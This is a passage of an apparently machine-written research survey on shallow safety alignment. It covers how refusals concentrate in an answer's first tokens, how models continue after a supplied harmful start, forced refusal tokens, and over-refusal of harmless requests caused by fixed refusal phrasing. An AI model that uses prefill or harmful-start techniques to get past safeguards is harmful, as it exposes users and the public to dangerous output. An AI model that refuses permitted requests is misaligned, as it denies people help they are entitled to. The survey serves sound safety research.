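- At a shifted position, it ranked fourth or lower. These figures leave 7.8% for this group, slightly more than the 5% to 7% that Lin and colleagues report across the three pairs.

The most frequent shifted tokens were mostly the first words of stock phrases, such as "Thank", "Of" (course), "Great" (question) and "Here" (are some). Others came from warnings and refusals, such as "However", "cannot" and "sorry". In an answer about a dog breed, the word "Chihuahua" and the details of its size were not shifted. The shifts were concentrated near the start of the response. Within about five tokens, the aligned model's choice had an average rank below 5 in the base model's list, and the two models kept converging after that.

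These results match the prediction, but the method makes a match more likely in two ways. First, a list of the most frequent shifted tokens will mostly contain words that fit many answers. If fine-tuning had changed 500 facts, each change would probably involve a different word, and none would reach the top of the list. Second, at each position the base model was given the aligned model's text so far. Once an answer has begun "Thank you for asking! The", the base model can much more easily continue in the same way. An earlier shift can therefore leave later positions unshifted, so a low count of shifted positions does not mean that fine-tuning had little effect on the whole answer.

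*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, shows that shifts in a model's probabilities at a few token positions can greatly affect its accuracy. The team compared Qwen2.5-32B with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check. At more than 83% of positions in one version and 98% in another, the trained model's probabilities were almost identical to the base model's. Yet when the team inserted a small fraction of the trained model's token choices into the base model's solutions, accuracy gradually rose towards the trained model's level. Inserting a similarly small number of the base model's choices into the trained model's solutions removed the improvement.

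The team found shifts at many more positions in an SFT version of the same base model. The shifts were larger near the start of the response, as in Lin and colleagues' results, but remained elevated throughout. The responses were solutions to competition mathematics problems, where fine-tuning has much more to change than in a typical chat answer.

Reasoning models, which write out long worked solutions before answering, also differ from the earlier pattern, in which an ordinary chat model and its base model agreed more as a response went on. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with several 1.5-billion-parameter models. The most common differences were still in stock wording, such as "wait", "perhaps" and "let". But over the course of a response, the rate of disagreement between the large reasoning model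 and the non-reasoning models fell to about 20% and then rose to about 30%.

Li and colleagues traced much of this disagreement to the starts of sentences. Within a sentence, disagreement fell from about 40% to 15% after the first few tokens, then jumped again when the next sentence began. The difference in size does not seem to explain the pattern, since a small reasoning model from the same family agreed closely with the large one throughout. A long solution therefore has, in effect, many openings, with stock wording at each one.

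### How much the output layer can learn by itself

Counting shifted tokens doesn't show whether a change in wording reflects a deeper change in the model. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two kinds of change in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* by limiting which part of the model could change.

A language model processes text through many layers, which combine information from different words into a list of numbers, h. A final output layer multiplies h by a matrix W to produce a score for every possible next token. Chen and colleagues kept all the earlier layers of the base model fixed and trained only an adjustment to the output matrix, ΔW, so that the scores became

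$$z = (W + \Delta W)\,h$$

Chen and colleagues trained this adjustment to match the aligned model's token probabilities on the same text, using questions from the four datasets they later tested it on. The adjustment could change which words the model chose but not how it processed the request. They define "superficial knowledge" as what a model can gain in this way.

They then compared the base model, the base model with the adjustment, and the aligned model on each test. The tests covered grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), truthful answers to questions that invite misconceptions (TruthfulQA), toxic text (ToxiGen) and harmful requests (AdvBench). The percentages below, calculated from their scores, are the share of the aligned model's improvement over the base model that the adjustment recovered.

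| Base model | Mathematics | Truthfulness | Toxicity | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 53% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-2-13B | 62% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 25% | 74% | 100% | 93% |
| Qwen-3B | 38% | 74% | 100% | 100% |

For the two Llama models together, this comes to 58% of the gain in mathematics and 78% of the gain in truthfulness. The truthfulness and harmful-request tests had only 100 questions each, so small differences between models on them mean little. The gap between mathematics and these two safety tests is much too large and consistent to dismiss as an effect of the small number of questions.

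One GSM8K problem asks for the total cost of three kinds of pastries, and the correct answer is $694. Llama-2 added the three prices per dozen and got $203. With the adjustment, it opened with "To find the total cost" and worked out the cost of each kind correctly, but then added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894. The aligned model used a similar layout and added the numbers correctly. In another problem, a man runs three sprints three times a week, and the adjusted model ignored the second "three".

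The adjustment worked best over roughly the first ten tokens of the answer, where it made the base model's probabilities almost the same as the aligned model's, even though the two had differed most there. Later differences were smaller but harder to remove. This is strong evidence that a model can learn its opening habits without changing how it processes the request. It also fits the finding that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of an answer.

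The openings can affect correctness. The adjustment raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 3.7% to 14.0%, though it taught the model no new way of processing a mathematics problem. Chen and colleagues attribute the gain to the step-by-step structure, which made the model more likely to use abilities it already had.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues had proposed a more general version of this idea in *LIMA*. Their superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, while alignment teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. If so, a small set of demonstrations should be enough for alignment. Human judges rated answers from their model, trained on 1,000 demonstrations, as equal to or better than GPT-4's for 43% of the test requests. The result was striking in 2023, but it measured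 which answers people liked, and most of the requests had no single correct answer.

Lin and colleagues skipped fine-tuning altogether. They gave base models a prompt with general instructions and three example answers in the familiar assistant layout of introduction, list and summary. OpenAI models scored the responses on six criteria. Mistral-7B with this prompt averaged 4.63 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for the SFT version.

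The advantage did not hold widely. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) tried the same prompt with more base models on another benchmark. The prompted models were competitive on the first turn of a conversation, but only two matched their fine-tuned counterparts, and Lin and colleagues had already tested both. The prompted models did significantly worse on the second turn, possibly because the prompt contained no example of a longer conversation.

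Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) raised a more serious objection in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They fine-tuned models on increasing numbers of task-specific examples and sorted the errors by type. Most of the improvement in formatting came within the first 100 examples, much as the hypothesis would predict, but errors in reasoning and arithmetic continued to fall as they added more. They also trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on the LIMA demonstrations and another on 1,000 GSM8K problems. The LIMA model got 14.7% of the test problems right and the GSM8K model 46.5%, yet a GPT-4o judge preferred the LIMA model's answers 84.4% of the time. Preference ratings like those behind the original hypothesis can evidently miss a large difference in competence.

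Fine-tuning also changes more than style on factual questions. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) compared probabilities for the first token of an answer. The pre-trained models favoured common words such as "the" and "a", and fine-tuning typically moved probability towards words more relevant to the question. Fine-tuning can also make the content worse. Lin and colleagues themselves report that Mistral-7B, given their prompt, correctly answered that Facebook's parent company had changed its name to Meta, while the fine-tuned version said the name had not changed.

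*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) supports a narrower claim about style. A few stylistic tokens, such as "Sure", were enough to steer a base model into the narrow range of continuations typical of aligned models. The base model must therefore have already learned that range, and the opening selected it. This would help explain why demonstrations can establish a stock style so quickly, but the range measures how varied the answers are, not whether they are correct.

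The most thorough recent test, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026), changes the definition of superficial adaptation. It measures the length of the shortest computer program that can reach a given score on a task using a pre-trained model. The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the model's parameters. Adaptation is superficial if a short program achieves a high score.

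By that standard, they found considerable support for the hypothesis, even in mathematics. Without adaptation, their three pre-trained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of about 545 bytes (4,358 bits) raised the score of the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. A program of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much larger programs helped little more. Vergara-Browne and colleagues accept Raghavendra and colleagues' finding that a few examples are not enough for a model to reach its best possible score, but argue that reaching a high score can still take very little information. They also see no reason to restrict "superficial" to the output layer, as Chen and colleagues did. In their comparison, training only that layer produced neither short programs nor high accuracy.

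However, a short program may encode something other than style. A few hundred bytes could hold a stock opening, a request to work step by step, or a useful method for solving the problem. The new definition specifies how much information adaptation needs, but leaves out the original claim that the model mainly learns which format to use.

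## How much do the first words decide what follows?

A language model writes an answer from left to right and, in ordinary use, cannot go back to change a word. Each new token depends on the request and on all the tokens already written. The probability of a whole answer y to a request x is therefore a product:

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x)\; p(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\; p(y_3 \mid x, y_1, y_2)\cdots$$

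Changing the probability of the first word can change the outcome even if the probability of each later word, given the words before it, stays the same. Suppose a model starts its answer to a request with "Sure" 70% of the time and "Sorry" 30% of the time. It goes on to help in 95% of the answers that start with "Sure" and 5% of those that start with "Sorry", so it helps about 68% of the time. If training lowers "Sure" to 2% and raises "Sorry" to 98%, but doesn't change how often the model helps after each word, it helps only about 7% of the time.

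### Why models continue as they began

Base models already tend to continue the kind of answer they have started. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) took 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer, and measured the probability that two Llama base models gave to each token of both responses. In both cases, the probability rose steeply after the first few tokens and then levelled off at around one half, which is high for ordinary prose, where many different words could come next.

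Lyu and colleagues argue that this tendency explains why safety training mainly changes the opening. The better a model already predicts a token, the less that token adds to the gradient described in the previous section. An unlikely first word of a refusal contributes almost −1, but a later word that the model predicts with 99% probability contributes only −0.01, so that later word does little to change the model.

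But the proof assumes that the later tokens are almost certain, and a token with probability one half still contributes −0.5. A refusal also has far more later tokens than opening ones. The argument explains why each opening token has a large effect on training, but it doesn't establish that the rest of the answer will barely change.

### Base models that begin with a refusal

The idea that a model's safety depends on the first few words of its answer comes mainly from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They gave models 330 harmful requests and used GPT-4 to judge the answers. The safety-trained models nearly always opened with the same few words. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the safety-trained version of Gemma-7B began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

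Qi and colleagues then gave openings like these to the base models, which had received no safety training, and let them write the rest of each answer. The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-4 judged harmful.

| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
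| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Without a supplied opening, the aligned versions gave harmful answers 0% and 2.1% of the time. A five-word opening therefore made the base models look about as safe as the aligned ones. More specific openings worked better, probably because they leave fewer ways to continue. "I apologize" can introduce a correction or a late reply, but "I apologize, but I cannot" almost has to lead to a refusal. The models presumably learned this from ordinary text, where people who begin by declining rarely do what was asked.

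A base model can have a low rate of harmful answers even if it rarely gives a good refusal, because some of its answers are nonsense. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) ran the base model Llama-3.1-8B on 687 harmful requests. A judge model classed 51.7% of the answers as harmless, but only 16.9% contained a recognisable refusal phrase. Many of the others were incoherent or repetitive. Some of the apparent safety in the table may come from answers like these.

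### Where the aligned models differ

Qi and colleagues also compared each aligned model with its base model, one token position at a time. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another. At position t, it is

$$D_t = \sum_{v} p_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\log\frac{p_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

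where v runs over every token that could come next. The divergence is zero if the two models give identical probabilities. Suppose only "I" and "Here" were possible. If the aligned model gave them 95% and 5%, and the base model 10% and 90%, the divergence would be about 2.0. If the two models gave 60% and 40%, and 55% and 45%, it would be about 0.005.

The researchers used another model to generate harmful answers to the 330 requests, then measured the divergence on those answers. At each position, both models received the request and the harmful answer up to that point. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later in the answer, so the aligned model's predictions were fairly close to the base model's once a harmful answer was under way. Lin and colleagues had found a similar concentration of changes outside safety, but on answers that the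 aligned models themselves had written.

Qi and colleagues call this pattern shallow safety alignment and attribute it to gaps in the training. People who write demonstrations don't begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through, so SFT provides no examples of a late refusal. Reinforcement learning almost never penalizes a model for continuing a harmful answer, because a model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever begins one. Safeguards that rely so heavily on the opening are easier to undo than those that work throughout an answer.

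### Training a model to recover from a bad start

If the missing examples are the cause, adding them should help. Qi and colleagues built 256 sets, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, they trained the model to refuse right after the request, and half the time they first inserted between one and 100 tokens of the harmful answer, as if the model had started to comply and then stopped. The loss covered only the refusal, so the model did not learn to write the harmful part. The resulting text is abrupt because the refusal can begin in the middle of a step, and people would be unlikely to write such a demonstration unprompted.

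They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat this way, mixing in harmless requests with the model's own earlier answers to preserve its ordinary behaviour. Before this training, the model gave a harmful answer in 42.1% of cases after a bad start of five tokens, and in 57.0% after one of 40 tokens. Afterwards, the figures were 2.8% and 4.5%. The model also diverged more from the base model at later token positions than it had before. On a general benchmark, a judge preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down only slightly from 51.8%.

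This is good evidence that the training data, rather than some limit of the model, confined refusals to the start of responses. But Meta had not released its safety training pipeline, so Qi and colleagues could only add training to a model that was already aligned. They could not test what would happen if a developer included such examples from the beginning.

The effect of this kind of training also fades as the harmful start gets longer. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, found that models trained this way refused in only about 40% of cases after a harmful start of 500 tokens. The original training had covered starts of up to 100 tokens, so the models seem to have learned to recover within roughly that range, and less reliably beyond it.

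### What happens when every answer starts with a refusal

The experiments on base models used only harmful requests, which a model should refuse. But a fixed opening is the same whether a request is harmful or harmless. Chawla and colleagues tested both kinds of request by making the base model Llama-3.1-8B begin every answer with "I cannot comply with that request because...".

On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, the refusal rate rose from 17.5% to 97.7%. When the model was instead prompted to be safe, the rate was 15.6%. Refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 10% to 29% on the 100 requests in JBB-Benign and from 11.0% to 23.7% on 855 requests from OR-Bench-Hard, which resemble harmful ones more closely.

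These rates are approximate. Chawla and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any of 22 listed phrases, including "I cannot". The forced opening also contains "I cannot", so they must have left the opening out of the count, or every answer would have scored as a refusal. The 29% therefore covers only answers in which the model added another listed phrase. The model may have declined in other words in some of the remaining answers, which would make the true rate higher. The list also includes "illegal" and "harmful", which can appear in a helpful answer, so some of the 29% may not be refusals.

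AlignBeam itself steers the opening less rigidly. A small aligned model helps choose the first few tokens, the base model completes three versions of the answer, and a judge model picks the safest. When the small model influenced only the choice of starting tokens, refusals on AdvBench rose from 17.5% to 30.4%. With three steps of influence, they reached 92.7%. Extending the influence to 20 steps raised them only to 97.3%, but it also raised refusals on OR-Bench-Hard from 22.7% to 32.4%.

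### A single opening token

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, reduced the intervention to one token. They call the first few tokens of an aligned model's refusals "safety trigger tokens". To find them, they collected 72 refusals from a model and counted how often each first token appeared. For every later request, they sampled the first token of the response from those counts and let the model write the rest normally.

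The first token was "I" in 87.5% of refusals by Llama-2-7B-Chat, 86.1% of those by Vicuna-7B, and all of those by GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The other Llama and Vicuna refusals began with "As" or "It". Gu and colleagues suggest that template-like openings in human-written refusals are one cause, since a model can learn a single opening for all harmful requests instead of many.

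"I" works as an opening partly because it does little to restrict what follows. Llama-2 could still answer a question about wrapping a present by beginning "I'm glad you asked!" Longer openings were more restrictive. Forcing one token lowered Llama-2's average quality score for ordinary answers by 1.46%, two tokens by 11.13% and four by 23.50%. The harmfulness score was the same with two tokens as with one, and only 3.13% better with four.

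Forcing even one token, "I", at the start of a response made some models perform worse. On XSTest, which includes 250 safe questions containing alarming words, Llama-2's refusal rate hardly changed, from 41.2% to 42.4%, but Gemma-2-9B's rose from 12.0% to 20.8%. Mathematics scores stayed almost the same, but Qwen2.5-7B's score on a programming test fell from 71.95% to 63.41%, even though the researchers had removed the introductory sentence that the forced "I" produced. Gu and colleagues call the loss on the mathematics and programming tasks extremely marginal, which is hard to reconcile with a drop of more than eight points.

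Gu and colleagues tested whether the particular token mattered by replacing it with "Hi" and giving the models harmful requests in disguised form. Vicuna gave harmful answers to 88% of these requests with no forced token, 46% with "Hi" and 6% with its usual refusal token. For Llama-2, the figures were 18%, 18% and 0%. Gu and colleagues conclude that the refusal token activates a safety mechanism that the model learned during alignment. The comparison shows that "Hi" is a poor substitute, but Qi and colleagues had obtained a similar effect from base models without alignment training. Testing base models with a forced "I" would help to separate learned safety from the ordinary patterns of English.

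A model can also depart from its opening. When Chawla and colleagues steered the first six tokens of DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, a mathematics model without safety training, it produced a refusal and then gave the harmful answer anyway, so they had to extend the steering to 20 tokens. A model with strong safety training can do the reverse. In one of Gu and colleagues' examples, Llama-2 opened with "I'm happy to help!" and declined in the next sentence.

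### Signs of harm deeper in an answer

A model may continue a harmful answer even though its internal state contains clear information that the answer is harmful. Zhang and colleagues found this information by inserting the assistant header again partway through an answer and examining the numbers the model computed there. The assistant header is the part of the chat template that marks the start of the assistant's turn.

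They trained a simple linear classifier on these numbers, taken every 25 tokens from 30,000 harmful and harmless conversations. It told harmful from harmless answers with more than 99.5% accuracy on conversations it had not seen. The same kind of classifier did worse when it used the numbers at the last ordinary token of the answer. At the header, the two kinds of answer became easier to separate as the answer went on, and in later tests the classifier still worked almost perfectly after 2,500 tokens.

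A classifier trained on enough examples could be highly accurate even if the model doesn't use this information, because a harmful answer contains plenty of evidence that it is harmful. Zhang and colleagues found stronger evidence in a second experiment, which used no classifier. They inserted the header at regular intervals and let the model write up to 20 tokens after it. After 500 tokens of a harmful answer to an AdvBench request, Gemma-2-9B refused in 0.4% of cases without the inserted header and 90.8% with it.

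This result qualifies the claim that safety is only a few tokens deep. The habit of refusing may be confined to the start, but the information needed to refuse is still available much later in the answer. The result is also consistent with openings being important, because the header comes immediately before the refusal in every safety demonstration. Inserting the header again lets the model start a new answer with the harmful text already in its context.

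Words later in a response can also decide what follows. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) made models write a short assessment of the user's intent, then a decision to comply or refuse, and then a reply. Even before any training, forcing the decision to "REFUSE" led to a safe reply in every case they tested. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct decisions in conversations whose harmful or harmless purpose they knew in advance.

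With this format, the KL divergence between the trained and untrained models no longer peaked at the first few tokens. It was spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded during the reply. Training without the decision line reduced safety on every test, and on conversations written by human testers, safety fell below that of the original model. Removing the assessment reduced safety much less.

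With both parts in place, the average share of safe replies from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 59.9% to 90.4% across five sets of harmful conversations. The model also refused more harmless requests, going from 10.0% to 20.4% on XSTest and from 30.0% to 54.4% on a second set. Having the model make an explicit decision gave the researchers more control over what followed, but that decision was still often wrong.

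## Do fixed refusal sentences make models refuse harmless requests?

Training on a fixed refusal sentence makes models refuse more harmless requests, particularly ones that sound dangerous. The most direct evidence is Kim and Kim's experiment, introduced earlier, which varied only how the example answers declined harmful requests. When they removed the refusal statement and kept the rationale, Llama-3.1-8B answered 71% of the harmless questions that sounded dangerous, up from 39%.

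### Taking a refusal apart

Kim and Kim took their 256 safety demonstrations from a public dataset in which 1,922 of the 2,163 answers already opened with a refusal phrase and then explained the problem. They had a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, put every answer in that order and then produce several variants, changing as little else as possible. They then fine-tuned each base model on each variant, mixed with the same ordinary demonstrations.

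The table shows the percentage of XSTest-Safe questions that each model answered. XSTest-Safe is the set of 250 harmless XSTest questions with alarming wording, such as "How can I kill a Python process?"

| Safety answers in the training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, then rationale | 39% | 49% | 44% | 37% |
| Statement in the middle of the rationale | 58% | 57% | 56% | 61% |
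| Statement at the end | 60% | 60% | 54% | 61% |
| Statement alone | 48% | 56% | 50% | 31% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then rationale | 44% | 55% | 51% | 54% |
| One of 15 varied statements, then rationale | 55% | 63% | 44% | 43% |
| Rationale alone | 71% | 75% | 68% | 65% |
| Rationale alone, in generic terms | 66% | 69% | 60% | 60% |
| Rationale alone, naming the requested action | 80% | 83% | 72% | 72% |

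Removing the opening statement raised compliance by 24 to 32 points on XSTest-Safe and by 18 to 22 points on OKTest, a second set of 300 harmless questions. When asked how to blow up a balloon, the Llama model trained on both the opening statement and the rationale apologised and said it couldn't give information about anything potentially harmful, while the one trained only on rationales gave instructions.

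To control for answer length, Kim and Kim cut each rationale to its first sentence, which made the answers about as short as the refusal statements. Llama still answered 74% of the questions, compared with 48% after training on the refusal statements alone.

More examples of the fixed sentence made false refusals more common. With 2,048 safety demonstrations instead of 256, Llama trained on the fixed sentence alone answered only 16% of XSTest-Safe prompts. Llama trained on 2,048 rationales answered 70%, almost the same as with 256.

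The last two rows of the table concern the rationale. A request-specific rationale names the illegal act, such as counterfeiting money, while a generic one refers only to "this kind of behavior". The generic version is also boilerplate because it would fit almost any refusal. All four models answered fewer harmless questions after training on it. Kim and Kim think that naming the action and its risk gives the model more information about what was wrong with the request.

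### The apology or the repetition

Moving the apology to the end of the answer recovered much of the lost compliance, even though the answer still contained the same refusal. For Llama, this change alone accounted for 21 of the 32 points. But the safety answers also no longer began with the same words, so the loss could have come from either the apology's position or the repeated opening.

Kim and Kim tried to separate the two by replacing the apology with "Thank you for asking!", which has nothing to do with refusing. Llama answered 44% of the questions, only five points more than with the apology. When asked how to fix a cracked pipe, the model trained with the thank-you recommended a plumber, while the one trained on plain rationales explained how to use epoxy putty.

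However, only the safety answers opened with thanks, so the opener still distinguished refusals from ordinary answers. If every answer in a dataset began with "Thank you for asking!", the phrase would not separate the two. The result therefore does not show that polite openers in general cause refusals.

Training on fifteen different refusal statements, some formal and some sympathetic, raised Llama's compliance with harmless requests from 39% to 55%, but Gemma's stayed at 44%. Varying the apology helped Llama and Mistral more than replacing it with thanks did, while replacing it helped Gemma and Qwen more. Both the repetition and the refusal itself seem to matter, to degrees that depend on the model. However, Mistral complied with 10% of the harmful requests in AdvBench after training on varied statements, compared with 1% after training on the fixed one.

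The gradient arithmetic given earlier suggests why a repeated opening would have this effect. If the safety demonstrations, which make up a fifth of the dataset, all start with "I'm sorry", training on each one raises the probability of the same first token. Rationales start in different ways, so their effect is spread over many first tokens and depends more on the request.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because the effect also appears without any fine-tuning. Kim and Kim prompted base models with five example answers, as Lin and colleagues had done. Llama answered 52% of XSTest-Safe when the refusals in the prompt had both parts and 81% when they had only rationales. A base model evidently continues a pattern of apologising in its prompt.

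### What the model reacts to

Kim and Kim also measured how certain each model was about its first token, using entropy:

$$H = -\sum_v p(v \mid x)\,\log p(v \mid x)$$

Here p(v | x) is the probability that the answer to request x starts with token v. With natural logarithms, entropy is zero when one token is certain and about 1.10 when three tokens are equally likely.

| Requests | Llama trained on both parts | Llama trained on rationales alone |
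|---|---|---|
| Harmful (AdvBench) | 0.04 | 1.11 |
| Harmless but alarming (XSTest-Safe) | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| Ordinary (AlpacaEval) | 0.62 | 0.76 |

The 0.04 follows almost directly from the training data, since every safety answer opened with a refusal. The 0.25 is more interesting because the training data did not pair these harmless questions with refusals, yet the model was much more certain about how to begin its answers to them than it was on ordinary requests. The other three base models had the same pattern.

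To find out which words were responsible, Kim and Kim blanked out one token of the request at a time, measured how the entropy changed, and then inspected the influential words by hand. For 79 XSTest-Safe questions, Llama trained on both parts was most sensitive to an isolated risky word in 48 cases, to a meaningless word in 24, and to words that carried the meaning of the request in seven. After training on rationales alone, it was sensitive to meaningful words in 78 of the 79.

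This looks like a shortcut, but the method may exaggerate the contrast. If a model nearly always starts its refusals with the same token, removing the word that prompted the refusal will greatly change the entropy. The classification also relied on human judgement about which words were meaningful, and it covered only Llama.

The keyword experiment is a better test because it changed the training data. Kim and Kim chose five words: "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". In each of five variants of the data, they added the refusal statement only to the roughly 51 answers whose requests contained one of the words, and left the others as plain rationales. They tested each model on 50 harmless requests per word.

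Compliance usually fell most for the word paired with the statement. Llama's compliance with "shoot" requests fell from 88% to 72% when "shoot" was paired with the statement, but stayed between 88% and 90% when another word was. For "money" requests, its compliance fell from 60% to 36% when "money" was paired with the statement, but it also fell to 42% in each of the other four variants, so most of the drop was not due to the pairing.

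Each word was tested with only 50 requests, so Llama's six-point drop on "kill" amounts to three requests. The overall pattern is much stronger evidence than the individual gaps. In all 20 combinations of model and keyword, compliance was lowest, or tied for lowest, in the variant that paired the statement with that word. Averaged over the four models, compliance fell by about 17 points for the paired word and 6 points for the others. The statement seems to make models associate refusal with particular words and also refuse more often in general.

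### How well the result holds up

Removing the statement reduced false refusals, but it also made some models comply with more harmful requests. On MaliciousInstruct, a set of 100 harmful requests, compliance as judged by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct rose from 2% to 6% for Llama, from 0% to 6% for Mistral and from 2% to 3% for Qwen, and stayed at 3% for Gemma. When GPT-5.1 judged the answers, Llama's compliance rose from 0% to 2% and the other three models' compliance did not increase.

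With 256 safety demonstrations, training on rationales alone probably makes models slightly less safe, since smaller models also complied with harmful requests more often and none of the models complied less. With 512 demonstrations, the difference on MaliciousInstruct was larger for three of the four main models, reaching nine points for Mistral. With 2,048, it was at most one point for any of the four, while the advantage on XSTest-Safe remained between 18 and 35 points. On four sets of harmful requests that included attempts to get around safety training, models trained on rationales alone did about as well as those also trained on the refusal sentence.

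The main experiments used models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, but the result also held for two much larger ones. Removing the statement raised XSTest-Safe compliance from 50% to 75% for Llama-3.1-70B and from 42% to 79% for Qwen2.5-72B. Both are older models, and the largest current ones could behave differently.

A more serious problem is the definition of a false refusal. Under the judge's instructions, any answer with a refusal, disclaimer or ethical caution counted as one, even if the model then gave the information. In Kim and Kim's own example, the model apologised for having no physical abilities and then offered tips on shooting a goal in football. A user might find the apology irritating but would still get the tips.

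Some of the 32-point gap may therefore reflect a difference in apologies rather than in help. Kim and Kim checked the judge against human evaluators and found good agreement, but they checked only answers from Llama trained on rationales alone. They did not check the models trained on the statement, which probably apologised more often. Using GPT-5.1 as the judge gave almost the same gap, 38% against 70%, but under the same strict criteria.

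The small training set may also have influenced the size of the effect. Meta's released chat version of Llama-3.1-8B answered 85% of XSTest-Safe and complied with 4% of MaliciousInstruct. It refused fewer harmless questions than any of Kim and Kim's Llama models and was not much less safe. Meta has not disclosed enough about the model's training to explain this result.

### Harmless words that become cues

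*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examines requests rather than refusals. A harmful request usually contains a lot of harmless wording. When the training data pairs the request with a refusal, the model can associate the refusal with any of that wording. Xue and colleagues call this harmless wording "refusal triggers".

One of their examples is a request for instructions on breaking into a locked filing cabinet and stealing documents from an office. GPT-4o removed the harmful part, leaving a question about how to open the cabinet and retrieve the documents legally and securely. To check that the new question was harmless, the researchers confirmed that GPT-4o would answer it.

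They also had GPT-4o rewrite each trigger at three increasing distances from the original. At the first level, it paraphrased the trigger. At the second, it could drop one detail, which in this example was "legally". At the third, it could drop any number, and the example became "Discuss how to safely obtain documents from an office environment."

The training objective weighted the two kinds of demonstration:

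$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}}$$

At α = 1, the model trained only on refusals and, as expected without examples of helpful answers, refused between 96% and 100% of the test questions after ordinary SFT. The table gives the more informative results for α = 0.2. The SFT experiment used a version of Llama 3 that rarely refuses. The other experiment used Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qi and colleagues' method, which puts the start of a compliant answer before the refusal.

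| Harmless test question | Llama 3 before | Llama 3 after SFT | Llama 2 before | Llama 2 after the second method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original trigger | 3.6% | 71.4% | 22.2% | 66.9% |
| Level 1 | 3.2% | 70.6% | 16.6% | 66.1% |
| Level 2 | 3.2% | 64.3% | 14.9% | 62.3% |
| Level 3 | 2.0% | 45.4% | 3.2% | 31.7% |

Refusals became less common as the questions moved away from the training requests, which supports the idea of triggers. The Llama 3 results are clearer because that model refused few questions at any level beforehand. Llama 2 was already less likely to refuse the Level 3 questions, so the new training doesn't account for all of its decline. Refusals also spread to questions that had lost most of the original details, as the 45.4% figure shows.

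Xue and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations of ordinary requests. The requests that Llama 2 refused were closer to the triggers than the ones it answered were. This fits the explanation, but closeness alone does not show that the triggers caused the refusals.

### Matched examples against generic ones

If a model has learned to refuse in response to harmless wording, demonstrations that answer requests with the same wording should weaken the association. Xue and colleagues made 248 such demonstrations from the triggers and compared them with about 22,000 ordinary ones from Alpaca. The table shows how often the Llama 3 model refused harmless requests.

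| Test set | Before safety training | With 22,000 generic examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koala (general chat) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| JailbreakBench, harmless half | 10.0% | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| SQL-1K (database queries) | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| OR-Bench-Hard (alarming but harmless) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |

The matched examples worked much better, but every refusal rate in the last column is still higher than the corresponding rate before safety training. This contradicts Xue and colleagues' claim that the examples brought refusals "below the baseline level". In the same experiment on a Qwen model, four of the five rates were higher than the baseline and one was equal at zero. Refusals fell below the baseline in only two cases, both with other training methods. They fell from 56% to 39% in one case and by about half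 a point in the other.

The model trained on generic data also did oddly badly, refusing 96% of grade-school mathematics problems. Its problem goes far beyond misjudging alarming wording. Kim and Kim also combined refusals with Alpaca demonstrations, and their Llama models still solved about 57% of the problems in the same test. The weighting or some other part of Xue and colleagues' setup may therefore have made the generic data look worse than it usually is.

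Comparing versions of the matched data avoids this problem. Replacing the original triggers with the Level 2 rewrites, which could drop one detail, raised refusals on Koala from 21.1% to 54.6%, close to the rate with generic data, so small differences in wording evidently mattered a great deal. But the model trained on the original triggers also complied with more of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench: 8.0%, compared with 3.5% for the Level 2 version and 1.4% with generic data.

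### Counting refusals by their wording

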